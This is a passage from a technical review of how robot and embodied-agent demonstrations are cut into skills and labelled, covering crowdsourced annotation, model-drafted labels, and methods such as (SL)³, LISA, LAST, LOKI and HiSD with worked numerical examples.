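Two workers described each recording. Nair and colleagues removed nearly half of the recordings from the training data because workers wrote that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing. When the researchers put these recordings back, the robot's average success rate on five test tasks, with ten attempts at each, fell from 66% to 26%.

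The examples in the workers' instructions may have influenced what they wrote. Five of the examples appear word for word among the 25 most common labels. "Open the left drawer" would probably have been common anyway, since the robot was practising with drawers, but "grasp next to the marker" is an odd phrase for many people to come up with independently.

*Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022) had crowdworkers choose which segments of video to label. Its dataset, Language-Table, shows robot arms pushing coloured blocks around a board. The operators received prompts, such as making a square out of the blocks, but were free to ignore them. Workers watched a whole video of about ten minutes, picked out 24 behaviours, marked where each started and ended, and phrased it as a command.

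To see what difference this made, Lynch and colleagues also collected labels for random windows from some of the same data. They compared both sets of labels with commands that people gave a real robot during tests.

| | Combines several actions | Names an object or location to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows | 16% | 47% |
| Cuts chosen by workers | under 1% | 83% |
| Commands given in tests | under 1% | 84% |

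When workers chose where each behaviour began and ended, their labels closely resembled the test commands on both measures. This is good evidence that, at least for pushing blocks, people write more useful descriptions when they can make that choice.

Sixty-four workers produced 299,000 labelled clips with 87,000 distinct instructions, but these covered only 18% of the recorded hours. Lynch and colleagues found that labelling held them back more than operating the robots did, although they had 16 times as many annotators as robots. The limit of 24 behaviours may have contributed to the low coverage. Clips averaged 5.8 seconds, so 24 of them cover less than a quarter of a ten-minute video, and most of the footage would have stayed unlabelled even if workers had gone through every video once.

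### Human labels in 2025 and 2026

Finding the boundaries still takes much of the time. *ARM* (2026) reports that in a test with five annotators, each could mark the subtask boundaries in about 100 samples per eight-hour shift, or one every five minutes. When they only had to choose among three scores, each completed 250 per shift. For *RoboGaze* (2026), people marked events in computer-generated robot videos to a tenth of a second, which took about 24 times as long as the videos. They watched each clip once to understand it generally and again to spot possible events, then went through each event slowly to find where it started and ended. They also rated the severity of each event, so ordinary skill labelling may be faster.

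Many teams now have a model draft the annotations. For RoboAtom, Gemini 3.6 Flash proposes segments, and people correct the boundaries, step order, skill categories and descriptions. Another model then flags spelling mistakes and descriptions that don't match their category, and people decide what to change. Wei and colleagues put the cost of this human work at about $100 per hour of video. *FastUMI-100K* (2025) used GPT-4o to write preliminary annotations before people divided the recordings by hand and several annotators cross-checked the result. In *SuperSuit* (2026), people check the boundaries a model proposes and correct its labels, with a list of the task's subtasks on the screen.

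The division of labour in *RoboInter* (2026) is almost the reverse of ALFRED's. People split 230,000 recordings into clips themselves, but had to assign each clip to one of 15 skills the researchers had predefined. They also wrote descriptions, with ChatGPT drafts for reference.

Some datasets still rely on people for all the labels. *FineART* (2026) contains 40,543 recordings of a two-armed robot, totalling 1,718 hours. The people who labelled them had not operated the robot, worked without a vision-language model and could use any words they liked. A third team checked a sample. At Wei and colleagues' rate, labelling this much video would cost about $170,000, though that rate may not apply to annotators who start without a draft. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the annotations for *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025).

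Models are far cheaper. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) estimates that a vision-language model can describe one aspect of a million clips for about $1,100, or roughly a tenth of a cent per clip. That estimate is for clips that have already been cut, whereas Wei and colleagues' $100 also pays for people to correct the clip boundaries.

Human labels can also be poor. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes one robot dataset with only 104 distinct instructions for 39,350 recordings, and another, assembled from many contributors, with labels such as "lerobot_test". The researchers behind *MolmoAct2* used a vision-language model to rewrite the instructions in their training data, which raised the number of distinct instructions from about 71,000 to 146,000. But they also told the model to vary sentence length at random, so much of the increase may be new wording for the same behaviour.

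### What "crowdsourced" may leave out

Adding more workers to ALFRED would have done little to broaden its instructions. Shridhar and colleagues collected up to six directives for each of more than 700 demonstrations, and found that after the third, each additional worker contributed fewer than ten new words on average. Workers could not have added sweeping the floor, because none of the seven task templates allows for it. A program also chose the mix of objects, favouring those still rare in the dataset so that plungers would appear as well as apples. Agents trained on ALFRED can therefore learn many ways of asking for a small range of chores.

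A dataset called crowdsourced may owe only its words to the crowd. The table shows who or what made the other choices.

| Dataset | Chose the behaviour | Made the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Puig and colleagues, first set of programs | Workers, given a starting room | Workers, using a list of blocks |
| Shridhar and colleagues | Researchers' templates and a program | A planner |
| Lynch and Sermanet | People playing with a simulated arm | Random selection |
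| Nair and colleagues | A robot in training | Fixed length of 50 steps |
| Lynch and colleagues | Robot operators, with optional prompts | Workers |

Puig and colleagues made a second dataset in which the workers had much less influence. They wrote a simple grammar that generated 5,193 programs using only the 12 actions their simulator could show, and asked people to describe each program. The descriptions were about as long as those in the first dataset, but their vocabulary was biased towards the words in the programs.

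## How can a model label most demonstrations from a few human annotations?

Once people have described some demonstrations, a model can use their descriptions to divide the rest into segments and name each one. Sharma and colleagues tried this on ALFRED with a method called (SL)³, short for semi-supervised skill learning with latent language. About 2,000 demonstrations had step-by-step instructions written by workers, and 19,000 did not. The method is "semi-supervised" because only some training examples have labels, and the language is "latent" because the model has to infer the missing instructions. At ALFRED's rate of $0.70 per directive, 2,000 directives cost $1,400 and 21,000 cost $14,700.

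ALFRED contains only 8,055 recordings, so the 21,000 demonstrations presumably count each recording once for every directive written about it. The 19,000 "unannotated" demonstrations lack only the step-by-step instructions. They still come with a goal, which in ALFRED is a sentence written by a worker. The 2,000 annotated demonstrations have an ordered list of instructions, but Sharma and colleagues left out ALFRED's segment boundaries, so the model had to infer which actions each instruction describes.

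### Scoring labels and cuts together

(SL)³ gives a single probability to a demonstration, a list of labels for it and a way of cutting it. With I for the instructor and E for the executor, as before, the formula is:

p(d, g, m, α) ∝ Πₖ [ I(mₖ | m₁ … mₖ₋₁, g) · Πᵢ E(aᵢ | hᵢ, mₖ) · E(STOP | Hₖ) ]

- d is the demonstration, a sequence of observations and actions.
- g is the goal, such as "slice a tomato".
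- m is the list of labels, and mₖ is the label of segment k.
- α is the alignment, which gives each action the number of the segment it belongs to. It therefore fixes the cuts.
- aᵢ is action i, and hᵢ is what has happened so far in its segment: the earlier actions, and the observations up to the present one.
- Hₖ is the whole of segment k, and STOP is the executor's signal that it has finished.
- Πₖ means "multiply over all segments", and Πᵢ means "multiply over the actions in segment k".
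- ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula omits how common the goal is and how the environment responds, since neither policy affects these.

Each segment contributes three factors: how likely the instructor is to choose the label at that point in the plan, how likely the executor is to take the segment's actions when given that label, and how likely it is to stop where the segment ends. An odd plan lowers the first factor, and a badly placed segment boundary lowers the other two.

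The segment number either stays the same or rises by one from each action to the next. Labels therefore stay in order, and every action gets one. If an annotator leaves out a step, the model has to assign that step's actions to a neighbouring instruction. This is rarely a problem in ALFRED, where workers wrote an instruction for each segment, but it could be in a dataset like VirtualHome, where many programs lacked a step.

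The instructor in this formula depends only on the goal and its own earlier instructions. Unlike the MiniRTS instructor, it generates instructions without using observations of the environment.

### Cutting, naming and retraining in rounds

Good cuts depend on the labels, good labels depend on the cuts, and both depend on the two policies. (SL)³ improves one of these at a time while holding the others fixed:

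1. Cut every demonstration into segments.
2. Name the segments in the unannotated demonstrations, leaving the human labels as they are.
3. Retrain the instructor and the executor on the human and inferred labels together, then go back to the first step.

The executor can't help with the first round of cuts because the training data contain no stop signals to teach it where segments end. Sharma and colleagues found that an untrained executor produced extremely poor cuts. They started instead with a three-state hidden Markov model, which assumes that an unseen state determines which actions are likely at each moment. The model learns from the actions alone which actions are likely in each state and when the state changes, and each change becomes a cut.

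These first cuts matched ALFRED's own segments for 87.9% of actions. However, about 80% of the actions are navigation, and long stretches of walking are probably easy to keep in one segment. Accuracy may be lower where the robot handles one object right after another.

An inference network then generates an instruction for each segment, using the goal and the actions in that segment and the next one. Searching every possible sentence for the most probable one is infeasible, so the network learns to predict it directly, at first from the annotated demonstrations. Adding the camera images did not make the network's predictions more accurate, perhaps because the actions already include the names of objects, as in "put the cup on the table".

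In later rounds, the network also trains on its own labels, which can entrench mistakes. If it mislabels a type of segment, the executor learns the wrong label, and the next cuts depend on that executor. As the algorithm is written, an unannotated demonstration also keeps the number of segments that the hidden Markov model gave it, because each segment receives one label and re-cutting only moves the boundaries between segments.

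### Re-cutting four actions by hand

From the second round on, (SL)³ uses dynamic programming to make its cuts, a technique that solves a long problem by storing the best answers to shorter ones. Suppose a robot has taken four actions, and the labels in order are "pick up the knife" and "slice the tomato". The invented numbers below are logarithms of the probability that the executor assigns to each action under each label. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and a score closer to zero is better.

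| Action | "pick up the knife" | "slice the tomato" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn to the knife | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2. Grasp the knife | −0.2 | −4.0 |
| 3. Turn to the tomato | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 4. Slice | −5.0 | −0.1 |

To keep the sums short, we ignore the stop signal and assume that an action's score doesn't depend on earlier actions. Let F(i, j) be the best score for the first i actions if action i belongs to label j. Under the first label there is nothing to decide, so we just add up the column:

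F(1, 1) = −0.5, F(2, 1) = −0.7, F(3, 1) = −2.7

For all four actions and both labels, we try each place where the first label could end:

- after action 1: −0.5 + (−4.0 − 0.4 − 0.1) = −5.0
- after action 2: −0.7 + (−0.4 − 0.1) = −1.2
- after action 3: −2.7 − 0.1 = −2.8

F(4, 2) = −1.2, and the best cut comes after the robot grasps the knife, so turning to the tomato counts as part of slicing it. The next best cut, after action 3, scores 1.6 lower, which makes it about a fifth as probable.

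The general rule is:

F(i, j) = the largest value, over every k below i, of F(k, j − 1) + log E(actions k + 1 to i | mⱼ)

With a third label, the program would look up the stored scores for two labels instead of recomputing how to divide the earlier actions. This works because the executor receives only the current label, so the best way to divide the beginning of a recording doesn't depend on what comes later.

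For n actions and K labels, time grows in proportion to n² × K and memory to n × K. A typical ALFRED demonstration has 50 actions and seven or eight segments. With eight segments, n² × K is 20,000, while there are almost 86 million ways to place the seven cuts between them.

### What the annotators contribute

Without the annotators, the first round would have produced segments sorted into three numbered states, with no words attached. The 2,000 directives connect words to actions. Both policies start from T5-small, a small language model already trained on a large collection of text, which provides general knowledge of language. Such a model already associates slicing a tomato with finding a knife. With this head start, training on a tenth of the directives gave almost the same success rate as training on all of them.

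The instructor in (SL)³ writes each instruction word by word instead of choosing from a fixed list, so it can recombine the annotators' words into sentences that none of them wrote. It also reproduces their habits. One of its plans includes "pick up the yellow knife that is on the counter", although the instructor cannot see a knife or a counter. Such details are guesses at what a worker watching a video would have written.

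Sharma and colleagues replaced the annotators' descriptions of walking with two templates, "Find the [object]" for things that can be moved and "Go to the [object]" for appliances, furniture and containers. They took the object names from the symbolic plans behind ALFRED's demonstrations. The annotators had given detailed directions, such as which way to turn and how far to go along the counter, which are useless for planning in a kitchen the robot has never seen.

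This was a large manual edit of the inventory. Roughly half the sentences in the plans that Sharma and colleagues print follow these two templates. The edit also made part of the executor easy to replace. In some experiments, a separate navigation program carried out every instruction beginning with "Find", and the trained executor carried out the rest.

### Plans for unfamiliar goals

Sharma and colleagues gave the trained instructor goals with objects, verbs or combinations of steps that were missing from its training data. The table summarizes some of the instructor's plans.

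| Goal | Unfamiliar part | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Slice a heated apple | Order of steps | Heat the apple, fetch a knife, slice the apple in the microwave |
| Place two iPhones on the table | Object | Find the "cellphone", put the "iphone" on the side table, do the same again |
| Clean and cool a carrot | Object | Find the "lettuce", pick up the "carrot", wash it, put it in the fridge |
| Scrub some apple | Verb | Take an apple out of the bin, scrub it in the sink, put it on the counter |
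| Roll an apple | Verb | Pick up an apple, go to "the roll", roll the apple on it |
| Clean the bowl then slice it | Impossible step | Wash the bowl, fetch a knife, slice the bowl |
| Slice, clean, heat and clean a tomato | Number of steps | Slice it, heat a slice, put the slice in the sink |

The first plan successfully recombines steps in a new order, since objects in the training data were always sliced before they were heated. However, it omits taking the apple out of the microwave. The last plan leaves out the first cleaning, and Sharma and colleagues report that plans for very long goals often miss steps in this way.

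An instructor that learns only from sentences can combine familiar instructions for washing and slicing in the order the goal requires, but it cannot check whether a knife can cut a bowl. Success estimates like SayCan's might have ruled out the slicing step.

The manual edit also affects the plans for new objects. The sentences in the annotators' style use the new words "iphone" and "carrot", but the "Find" sentences just before them use "cellphone" and "lettuce", which are names from ALFRED's list. Similarly, a plan to clean a mask begins with finding a bar of soap. An executor that followed these plans literally would go to the wrong object for the carrot and the mask.

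These are selected examples, with no overall success rate. They also test only the instructor, and Sharma and colleagues note that the executor would need further work to carry out such plans.

### Annotating single segments of long recordings

(SL)³ needs annotators to list every step of a demonstration. *Data Augmentation for Instruction Following Policies via Trajectory Segmentation* (Hoepner, Tiddi and van Hoof, 2025) instead starts with annotations of single segments from long recordings of an agent doing one thing after another. Each annotation gives the segment's start, its end and an instruction from a finite list. The rest of each recording can stay unlabelled.

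Hoepner and colleagues' method, Play Segmentation, has to determine whether a stretch of a recording contains exactly one complete instruction. The annotated segments are all positive examples, so they made negative ones by shifting, lengthening and shortening them. If an annotator marked steps 40 to 80 as "open the drawer", then steps 50 to 90 and steps 40 to 65 would be negative examples. Dynamic programming finds the most probable set of cuts, and a labelling model then names each segment. (SL)³, by contrast, already has labels when it starts re-cutting.

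The computation required grows with the cube of the recording's length, so a recording twice as long needs eight times as much. Some recordings had more than 30,000 steps, so Hoepner and colleagues had to process them in shorter windows.

They tested the method in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent walks to coloured objects, and in CALVIN, where a simulated robot arm performs 34 types of task at a table. They kept 10% of the labels in BabyAI and 25% in CALVIN, then added automatically labelled segments to bring the training set back to its original size.

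| Training data | BabyAI: tasks completed | CALVIN: instructions completed in a row, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining labels only | 54.4% | 1.23 |
| Plus random windows | 5.3% | 1.17 |
| Plus segments from Play Segmentation | 70.2% | 1.48 |
| Plus correctly cut segments | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| All original labels | 90.7% | 1.70 |

A model named all the added segments in the middle three rows. When the cuts were correct, the results were close to those with all the original labels, so in these tests bad cuts lowered the results far more than bad names did. The labelling model was about 92% accurate on BabyAI segments with correct boundaries. On the segments that Play Segmentation cut, only 51.6% of the names matched the records. That figure is a lower bound on accuracy, because an agent on its way to a red key may also reach a yellow ball, which makes both names correct.

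Random windows hurt results most in BabyAI, where some instructions take much longer than others. Lynch and Sermanet's human annotators could describe a random window containing parts of two actions, but a model that has to choose one instruction from a list can't.

The added segments also changed how much practice the agent got with each instruction, though the list still had 34 entries. CALVIN's original labels were evenly spread over the tasks, but Play Segmentation found many more segments for some tasks than for others. The agent tended to improve most on the tasks that gained the most segments.

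### Choosing what to annotate

If people can annotate only a few recordings, it helps to choose them well. *SAGE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks such as pressing a yellow, a pink and a blue button in order. The buttons look almost the same after the robot presses them, so the robot needs to know which stage it has reached. To decide which recordings people should label, Wu and colleagues compared them frame by frame. For each unlabelled recording, they found the frame with the poorest match in the labelled set, and added recordings to that set one at a time to make the worst mismatch as small as possible.

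This procedure favours unusual recordings, which selecting by frequency would tend to leave out. A model trained on the chosen recordings then labelled the others. People had to label only about 13% of the recordings for the robot to keep its perfect success rate.

Choi, Son and Lim (2026), in *See Selectively, Act Adaptively*, spread labels with an even simpler method. For every moment in a few recordings of a two-armed robot, they marked which wrist camera was useful and whether the arms had to work together. They then gave each moment in the remaining recordings the label of the most similar labelled moments, judged by the position and speed of the arms and grippers. On a real-robot task, 77% of the camera labels were correct with one annotated recording and 97% with four, which took about 12 minutes to annotate. Using eight instead of four added less than half a percentage point.

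Both results come from labelling within a single task, where every recording has much the same stages. The labels are also just stages or simple categories, so unlike (SL)³, neither method has to generate a description of a new behaviour.

### Successors in 2026

The automatic annotation in *Cortex* uses a dynamic program much like the one in (SL)³, but needs only an ordered list of subtask names for each task. A vision-language model proposes rough boundaries in a few reference recordings. For the other recordings, the program measures how well each frame fits each subtask, using the robot's movements and the camera images. It adds a penalty for placing a boundary while the robot is moving fast and another for segments of unusual length. If pouring normally takes 20% of a recording, a pouring segment that takes up 50% gets a penalty proportional to (0.5 − 0.2)², or 0.09. Every recording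 of a task has to follow the same list in order, so if a robot drops a beaker and picks it up again, the recovery is labeled as part of one of the listed subtasks.

*FineVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of human-checked descriptions. The researchers grouped 972,247 robot recordings by the similarity of their movements and selected 47,159 representative ones, about 5%. A model drafted detailed descriptions of these, and people checked them against the videos and corrected them. The researchers then trained a large vision-language model on the corrected descriptions to annotate new recordings. It correctly answered 68.2% of 1,030 questions about videos it had not trained on, up from 55.9% before this training.

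That is good evidence that the seed improved the annotator, but the researchers trained their robots only on descriptions that people had checked. Their experiments therefore don't show how well a robot would learn from the annotator's unchecked labels, and the researchers say people still need to verify these labels.

Other methods need people only to supply a list of permitted names and do some checking. In *ActMem* (2026), a vision-language model cuts real-robot recordings into stages and names each one with a phrase from a closed list. A program discards any name not on the list, and people check a sample of the results. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) annotates videos without human-labelled examples. A vision-language model cuts the videos into segments, assigns each segment to one of 18 action categories and writes an instruction for it.

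## How are skills discovered when nobody labels the steps?

An algorithm can find skills in recordings whose steps nobody has described, but it needs some basis for choosing where to divide the recordings. For (SL)³ and its successors, people provided that basis by describing some of the steps or listing their names. Without such help, very different sets of skills can fit the same recordings equally well.

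### Three inventories for two recordings

Suppose we have two recordings of a robot, each six actions long. In the first, the robot fetches a tomato in three actions and then rinses a mug in three more. In the second, it rinses the mug first. An algorithm could treat each action, each three-action task, or each whole recording as a skill. All three sets of skills reproduce both recordings perfectly.

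Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) observe in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* that skill-learning methods often treat either every action or a whole recording as a single skill. The first leaves the instructor with as many choices to make as an agent without skills, and the second produces skills that are useless for any task that differs from the recorded one.

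Many methods look for skills that make the recorded actions as probable as possible. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) describes this goal as "underspecified", because it has many solutions and only some of them help with new tasks. The proposed remedy, a method called LOVE, is to prefer the skills that give the shortest description of the recordings. This is the principle of minimum description length. Real methods count bits, but a rough count of stored actions and choices shows the idea:

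| Inventory | Actions stored in the entries | Choices needed to reproduce both recordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action is a skill | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Each recording is a skill | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Fetch the tomato, rinse the mug | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Compression helps only where behaviour repeats. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) scores how hard a task's solutions are to compress, and compares the score with how much experience LOVE's skills save. In a simple walking task with a score of 0, an agent with the skills needed less than a hundred-thousandth of the experience it needed without them. For a small Rubik's cube, with a score of 0.81, the agent still needed 73% as much experience with the skills as without them.

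Even with a good criterion, there are too many ways to cut a recording to try them all. A recording of 44 actions has 43 places to cut, which gives 2⁴³ combinations, or almost nine trillion. Two of the best-known methods avoid most of this search. LISA cuts at fixed intervals, and LAST uses a language model to rule out most of the cuts in advance.

### LISA: choosing the nearest code

*LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) used recordings that came with one instruction for the whole task, such as "pull the handle and move black mug right". Nothing in the data shows where the first part ends and the second begins. Crowdworkers had written the instructions for one of the two datasets, but they had not labelled any steps.

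LISA's instructor reads the whole instruction and the observations so far, and produces a vector. The system replaces this vector with the nearest one in a codebook, a learned list of K vectors. The executor receives the codebook vector and recent observations, but never the instruction. After H steps, the instructor chooses again. Replacing a vector with its nearest codebook entry is called vector quantisation:

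z̃ = f(l, sₜ, sₜ₋₁, …)

z = whichever of z¹ … zᴷ makes ‖z̃ − zᵏ‖ smallest

Here l is the instruction, sₜ is the observation at step t, f is the instructor's network, and the double bars denote distance. In the experiments, the vectors had 16 dimensions and K was 20 or 50.

Two dimensions and three codes are enough to show how this works. Let the codes be z¹ = (0, 0), z² = (4, 0) and z³ = (0, 3), and suppose the instructor produces z̃ = (3, 1). The squared distances are:

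- to z¹: 3² + 1² = 10
- to z²: 1² + 1² = 2
- to z³: 3² + 2² = 13

The executor therefore receives (4, 0). It would receive the same vector if the instructor had produced (2.5, 1), so any difference in meaning between those two outputs is lost. By contrast, (1.9, 0.2) and (2.1, 0.2) are close but map to different codes, because they lie on opposite sides of the line halfway between z¹ and z².

Training adjusts the whole system to reduce this loss:

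loss = L_BC + λ · ‖sg[z] − z̃‖²

L_BC is small when the executor gives the recorded actions a high probability. The second term is the squared distance between the instructor's output and its code. The stop-gradient sign, sg, treats z as fixed, so this term changes only z̃. Garg and colleagues set λ to 0.25, so in the example this term adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the loss. Training pulls z̃ towards (4, 0).

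The codes move separately, as running averages of the outputs assigned to them. With a 99% weight on the old position, and (3, 1) as the only new output, z² would move to (3.99, 0.01).

Choosing the nearest code also makes training harder. A tiny change in z̃ usually leaves the chosen code unchanged, so the executor's mistakes don't directly show how z̃ should change. LISA works around this by copying the executor's correction for z to z̃, as though the two vectors were the same.

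The code is the executor's only source of information about whether to close the drawer or turn the tap, so training has to make the codes carry this information, even though the loss doesn't require them to reproduce the instruction. Garg and colleagues estimated how much information the codes contained about the instructions and found that the amount rose during training.

LISA's developers also hoped that some codes would stand for a colour or a direction. The robot had practised moving the black mug right and the white mug down, so separate codes for "white" and "right" might have let it move the white mug right. They did not observe this, so LISA's codes did not work like templates with slots for colour and direction.

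### Cutting by the clock

LISA doesn't really solve where to cut a recording into skills. Each code lasts for H steps whether or not the robot has finished what it was doing, and a longer skill has to repeat its code. On BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI tasks in the experiments, recordings average 84 steps, so with H = 10 the instructor picks a code about nine times per recording.

Garg and colleagues tested several values of H on these tasks, with one training run for each. The agent completed 32% of tasks with H = 1, where every action is a skill, 52% with H = 5, and 47% with either 10 or 50. With H = 50, most recordings need only two codes, which is close to treating each recording as a single skill. But H also sets how many past observations the executor receives, so these results don't isolate the effect of how the recordings are cut.

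The number of codes mattered less. The agent completed 47% of tasks with 20 or 50 codes and 43% with 100. Removing the codebook and passing z̃ directly to the executor raised the completion rate to 51%, but the same change lowered success on a simulated robot arm from 66.7% to 60%. A closed list of codes can therefore lower performance, though it did not do so on the robot arm.

### Why k-means was not enough

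The codebook resembles the result of k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Garg and colleagues tested whether k-means alone could find the skills. For every moment in 1,000 BossLevel trajectories, they joined the vector for the instruction to the vector for the state. They grouped the joined vectors with k-means, used the centres as skill codes, and trained an executor on them.

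That agent completed 20.2% of tasks, compared with 49.1% for LISA. An agent with no codes completed 44.5%, so the k-means codes were worse than none. Garg and colleagues point out that the two halves of each joined vector come from different spaces, which makes the distance between vectors a poor guide to similarity. Two moments in similar-looking rooms could be grouped together even if their instructions were different. K-means had also finished before the executor began to learn, so nothing could correct groups that were useless for choosing actions. In LISA, the executor's errors change the instructor's outputs, which in turn move the codes.

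### LAST: GPT-4 makes the first cuts

LAST, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses language at the start but not at the end. The researchers gave GPT-4 each recording's goal and a list of its actions by name, such as "RotateRight90" and "PickupObject Apple", but no images. They asked it to cut the list into pieces of at most five actions and describe each piece.

In the printed example, GPT-4 split 44 recorded actions for microwaving a slice of apple into 13 pieces. Its descriptions of the pieces include "navigate to microwave step 2" and "retrieve microwaved apple slice". GPT-4 did not follow the request exactly. One piece has six actions, and the action that closes the microwave before heating is missing.

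LAST's next stage can remove these cuts but cannot add any. With 13 pieces there are 12 cuts to keep or remove, which leaves 4,096 possible combinations out of nearly nine trillion. GPT-4 put picking up the butter knife and slicing the apple into one piece, so LAST cannot separate them in this recording. Fu and colleagues therefore asked for short pieces, because shorter pieces make it more likely that every cut that matters is included.

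### Merging pieces into numbered skills

The second stage decides which pieces to merge and which skill code to give each merged piece. It uses variational inference, which trains a model to estimate hidden quantities. Here those quantities are βₜ, which is 1 if a new skill starts at step t and 0 otherwise, and kₜ, the skill code at that step.

The guessing model, q, receives the whole recording and GPT-4's descriptions. A second model, p, receives only the goal and what has happened so far. It learns to imitate q and later becomes the instructor. With E for the executor, o for the observations and G for the goal, the main objective is:

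J = Σₜ { log E(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, kₜ, G) − KL[q(βₜ) ‖ p(βₜ)] − KL[q(kₜ) ‖ p(kₜ)] }, averaged over the guesses of q

The first term is high when the executor can predict the recorded actions from the codes. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The two KL terms therefore penalize q for choosing cuts and codes that p could not have predicted without information about the future.

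Training maximises J − λL, where L is the description length. At each step, the probability that code k is in force is:

rₜ(k) = q(βₜ = 1) · q(kₜ = k) + q(βₜ = 0) · [k = kₜ₋₁]

The square bracket is 1 if k is the code already in use and 0 otherwise. The step increases L by −Σ rₜ(k) log rₜ(k), summed over the codes. This is the expected length of a message that identifies the next code.

Suppose GPT-4 has cut between "walk to the knife" and "pick up the knife", and the first piece has code 3. If the model starts a new skill at the cut, it chooses codes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares a model that will probably start a new skill with one that will probably merge the pieces.

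| | Starts a new skill with probability 0.9 | Starts a new skill with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| r(1) | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| r(2) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| r(3), the current code | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Description length | 0.92 | 0.35 |

Merging saves 0.57. Suppose that a single code for both pieces makes the recorded actions harder to predict and lowers the first term of J by 0.3. If we ignore the KL terms, merging is worthwhile with λ = 1. With λ = 0.1, the saving counts for only 0.06, which is less than 0.3, so the cut between the pieces stays.

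LOVE's penalty does not depend on which code was in use before, but in LAST, continuing with a likely code incurs a smaller penalty than replacing it. If code 3 had been the most probable choice after a cut, at 0.7, and code 1 the least probable, at 0.1, the description length in the right-hand column would fall from 0.35 to 0.15. By the same formula, a completely certain switch adds no penalty, so the penalty mainly discourages uncertain switches.

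The number of skills found still depended heavily on the weight λ, which someone has to choose. On ALFRED recordings, Fu and colleagues set λ to 1 and obtained 4 or 5 skills; λ = 0.1 gave 9 or 11, and λ = 0.01 gave 15 or 20. They left the penalty out at the start of training because otherwise the model could quickly settle on treating each whole recording as one skill.

### What happens to GPT-4's words

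GPT-4's descriptions help q decide what to merge, but neither p nor the executor receives them. The final skills are numbered codes, at most 100 during training and later cut to the ones used often. (SL)³ instead uses sentences as its instructions throughout. Fu and colleagues object that the best set of skills may be hard to express in language. A code can stand for a movement pattern that has no convenient name.

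GPT-4's words and cuts still affect the final codes. In tests on six household tasks, the version of LAST without GPT-4's cuts learned only the shortest task. The method also needs actions that already have names, so it can't be applied directly to a robot arm whose actions are lists of joint speeds.

### Codes for robots in 2026

Researchers continue to develop skill inventories that don't use words. One reason, according to *SkillPlug* (2026), is that skills defined by people or vision-language models are easy to interpret but may be the wrong size for the executor. Learned skills, however, often depend on what the scene looks like. SkillPlug gives an existing robot policy a library of learned skills and a router that selects from it. Its training objectives encourage skills that differ from one another and work in different scenes.

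*BooST* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) kept LISA's codebook but changed how the codes are learned. One network receives the instruction, the current image and an image from a little later, while another receives the robot's actions between the two images. Both networks choose from the same codebook, and a decoder has to reconstruct the actions from the chosen code and the current image. A person walking past in the background changes the images but not the robot's actions, so recording that movement in the codes would do little to help the decoder.

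BooST's codebook has two levels of 16 codes each, which allows 256 combinations. The second code describes what the first leaves out. Lee and colleagues trained the codebook on 76,000 robot recordings and then froze it. A smaller instructor learned to predict the codes from past observations alone, much as p learns from q in LAST.

Lee and colleagues separated the two stages partly because LISA completed no tasks in their tests on LIBERO, a simulated robotics benchmark. They attribute this to training the codes and the executor together, which was unstable on large and varied data. The codebook often collapsed, meaning the system used only a few of its codes. Garg and colleagues had seen a milder version when they gave LISA a simpler instructor, which used fewer skills than usual.

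*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) proposes LOKI, a method that uses a codebook to decide where to cut recordings into steps. The data were 71 recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, each labeled with one of three tasks. One task was to open the microwave, move the kettle, switch on the light and open a cabinet, in that order. The labels did not show when each step began.

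LOKI ties codes to tasks and then measures how clearly each moment belongs to one code. It gives each code a probability proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the code's distance from the instructor-style vector for that moment. It calculates the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one code dominates and high when several are equally likely. With the three codes from the LISA example, the vector (3, 1) has an entropy of about 0.003. The vector (2, 1.5) is equally far from all three codes and has an entropy of about 1.10.

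Low entropy suggests behaviour that belongs to one task, such as moving the kettle, while high entropy suggests behaviour that several tasks share, such as opening the microwave. LOKI cuts where the entropy changes sharply. To find smaller skills within each piece, it trains a second model to reconstruct short stretches of movement and adds a cut where the reconstruction suddenly gets worse. K-means then groups the resulting segments, and LOKI merges neighbours that fall into the same group.

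Finally, Zhu and colleagues require all recordings of a task to have the same sequence of skills. This removes stray cuts, but it would hide a real difference, such as an operator trying twice to open the microwave. Each skill that occurs in only one task gets its own number, so similar movements in different tasks might never share a number.

### Building a grammar from video

Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, use even less information. Their method, HiSD, finds skills from images alone, without instructions, task labels or recorded actions, although someone has to set the maximum number of skills. It assigns each video frame to a numbered skill by making the following total small:

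visual mismatch + α · (changes of skill between nearby frames) + λ · (departure from the expected share of each skill)

The first term groups frames that look alike. The second prevents the label from switching rapidly between skills, and the third discourages assigning almost every frame to one skill.

HiSD then shortens each recording to a list of skill numbers and looks for repeated sequences, using an algorithm from 1997 called Sequitur. Sequitur replaces any pair that occurs twice with a new symbol, and deletes any symbol that it uses only once. Suppose the list is 1 2 3 1 2 3:

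1. The pair 1 2 occurs twice, so A = 1 2, and the list becomes A 3 A 3.
2. The pair A 3 occurs twice, so B = A 3, and the list becomes B B.
3. A now appears only inside B, so Sequitur deletes it and writes B = 1 2 3.

B is a skill made of three smaller ones. An instructor can choose B or one of its parts, so the inventory has entries of different sizes.

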